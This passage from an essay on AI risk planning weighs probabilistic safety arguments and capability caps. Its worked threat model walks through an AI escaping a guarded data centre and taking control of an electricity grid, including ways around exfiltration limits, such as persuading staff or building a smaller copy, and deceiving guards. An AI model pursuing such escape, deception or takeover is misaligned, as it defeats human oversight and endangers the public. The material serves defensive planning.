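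Planners can reduce P(¬A) by adding independent arguments, as the LHC reviewers did, but they can never reduce it to zero. If three arguments each have a one in 100 chance of failing, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is one in a million. But if all three depend on an assumption that has a one in 1,000 chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is at least one in 1,000.

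The most serious difficulty is that nobody knows how to estimate P(X|¬A). For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths, and that the safety argument had a one in 10,000 chance of being unsound. With 6.5 billion lives at stake, the chance of disaster if the argument was unsound would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought this too bold to assume without further argument, and concluded that the safety report should not be treated as final.

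But a flaw in the report would not make a disaster likely. A black hole would still have to form, fail to decay, remain neutral and grow quickly, while similar black holes left the dense stars intact. A figure well below 0.15 percent therefore seems reasonable, though an explicit argument for it would have been better.

The philosopher David Thorstad raises a broader version of this difficulty in Reflective Altruism's *Epistemics*. He objects to writers who give an implausible claim a probability such as 1 percent without new evidence, then argue that the enormous stakes make it worth worrying about. One can almost always name another unlikely disaster, so the same reasoning would justify worrying about all of them. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies that a similar objection does not apply to AI, because the claimed probabilities of AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be a fair answer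 for AI risk as a whole, but it does not help with a single route in a threat model, where the probability is often a guess. Thorstad's objection is a good reason to ask for a mechanism before assigning a probability, but a sceptic who says "one in a billion" has to support that number too.

### From a cap to safety

Even a limit that certainly holds may not prevent any harm. The harm may not require what the limit rules out. For example, an AI does not need to forecast next year's weather to cause harm. The limit may also be far above the level that the harm requires, as most physical limits on computing are. Or the AI may reach the same end by another route. If molecular assemblers are impossible, a threat model that depends on them fails, but an AI could still use tools that already exist.

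In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer of RAND describes his team's study of how AI might cause human extinction. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too numerous, adaptable and widely spread. They thought that some people would survive a nuclear war even if an AI launched every warhead. But they could not rule out extinction through engineered pathogens or the deliberate mass production of powerful greenhouse gases. Their argument about nuclear weapons, though sound, therefore did not establish the broader hypothesis.

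The team also concluded that, on any of these routes, an AI would have to aim at extinction, control the physical systems involved, get people to help while hiding its purpose, and keep operating without human support. Blocking any one of these would stop every route the team studied, so a cap is most useful when it applies to something all the routes require.

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that an AI already in control would not need advanced technology and would be in no hurry. If so, a limit on how fast an AI can act protects people only until they lose control.

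Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, makes the best case for a cap based on time. In his model, an agent makes discoveries by choosing ideas to test, and a fraction r of the ideas would work. With probability β, which stands for its intelligence, the agent picks a good idea, and otherwise it picks at random. Each test therefore succeeds with probability

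β + (1 − β)r

If one idea in ten is good, an agent with β = 0.1 succeeds in 19 percent of its tests. A perfect chooser, with β = 1, always succeeds, so it is about 5.3 times as fast. It can be at most ten times as fast as that agent, however rare good ideas become. In Luuk's simulations, a perfect chooser finished in 9.4 units of time when tests were quick and digital, but needed 902 when each test took a hundred times as long.

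The tenfold limit holds only if both agents run the same tests, one at a time and at the same speed. A superintelligence might run a thousand tests at once, or design one test that settles many questions. Luuk also describes how an AI could avoid slow experiments altogether, either by gaining control of a dangerous system that people have already built or by doing all its work on computers.

### A worked threat model

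Suppose an AI in a guarded data centre tries to gain lasting control of a vital system, such as an electricity grid. For each step, the table separates what physical law or mathematics prevents from what only current practice prevents.

| Step | Limits from physics or mathematics | Limits from current practice |
|---|---|---|
| Copy itself out | A channel can carry only so many bits a second | Slow links, monitoring, searches of staff |
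| Find somewhere to run | It needs some energy, but the known minimum is tiny | Chips are scarce and use a lot of power |
| Get into the control system | It cannot beat the odds of guessing a random code | Ciphers nobody has broken, repaired software, staff who refuse to help |
| Learn how to use the system | It cannot learn a fact that leaves no trace in its data | Secret manuals, few chances to practise |
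| Keep people from taking the system back | It needs energy, and its signals cannot outrun light | Manual switches, machines that need human repair |

No physical law blocks any of these steps, but the most useful limit is on the first. If the AI's files take up a terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits, and the only outgoing connection carries a million bits a second, copying them takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. Intelligence cannot make that connection faster, and 93 days may be long enough for someone to notice. But the AI might build a smaller version of itself, find a faster link, or persuade an employee to carry out a disk. The limit helps only if the guards also block those alternatives.

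Planners then have to combine the probabilities of the steps. If each of the five steps had a 10 percent chance of success regardless of the earlier ones, the whole plan would have a 1 in 100,000 chance. But an AI that has escaped can work without supervision, which makes the later steps easier. If the first step has a 10 percent chance and each later step has a 50 percent chance once the previous one has succeeded, the whole plan has a 1 in 160 chance.

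A second route to control can matter more than any of these figures. Suppose planners prove this plan impossible, but the AI has a 1 percent chance of gaining control by persuading the grid's owners to put it in charge. Even with the proof, the total risk is 1 percent.

### Setting caps without proof

If planners accepted only the limits in the middle column of the table, they would have to assume an almost unlimited AI and would have no way to choose between defences. Suppose they are deciding whether a door needs one guard or three. The extra guards are worthless if the AI can persuade anybody of anything, and well worth paying for if it can probably deceive one guard but not three who must all agree. If the second assumption has an 80 percent chance of being right, the extra guards still have at least 80 percent of the value they would have if it were certain.

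A low cap may be correct, since AI progress could stall early. Ord suggests that different self-improving systems might stall at different levels. Nobody can calculate such a level in advance, so planners should test the cap regularly, for example by checking whether current models can deceive trained guards.

How sure planners need to be depends on what they would lose. It makes sense to leave a threat unguarded if

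P(cap is false) × P(harm if it is false) × loss < cost of guarding

Suppose a cap is 99 percent likely to be right, the chance of harm if it is wrong is 10 percent a year, and protection against the threat costs $1 million a year. The overall chance of harm is then 0.1 percent a year. If the harm would cost $50 million, the expected loss is $50,000 a year, and planners can reasonably rely on the cap. If it would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and they should pay for protection even though the cap is probably right.

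The rule at Castle Bravo suggests how to handle irreparable losses. Planners could assume the AI's most probable abilities when protecting equipment and money, and a much higher upper limit on those abilities when protecting lives. Like Ogle's limit for the aircraft, this upper limit should cover the worst calculated result and leave a margin for mistakes in the calculation.
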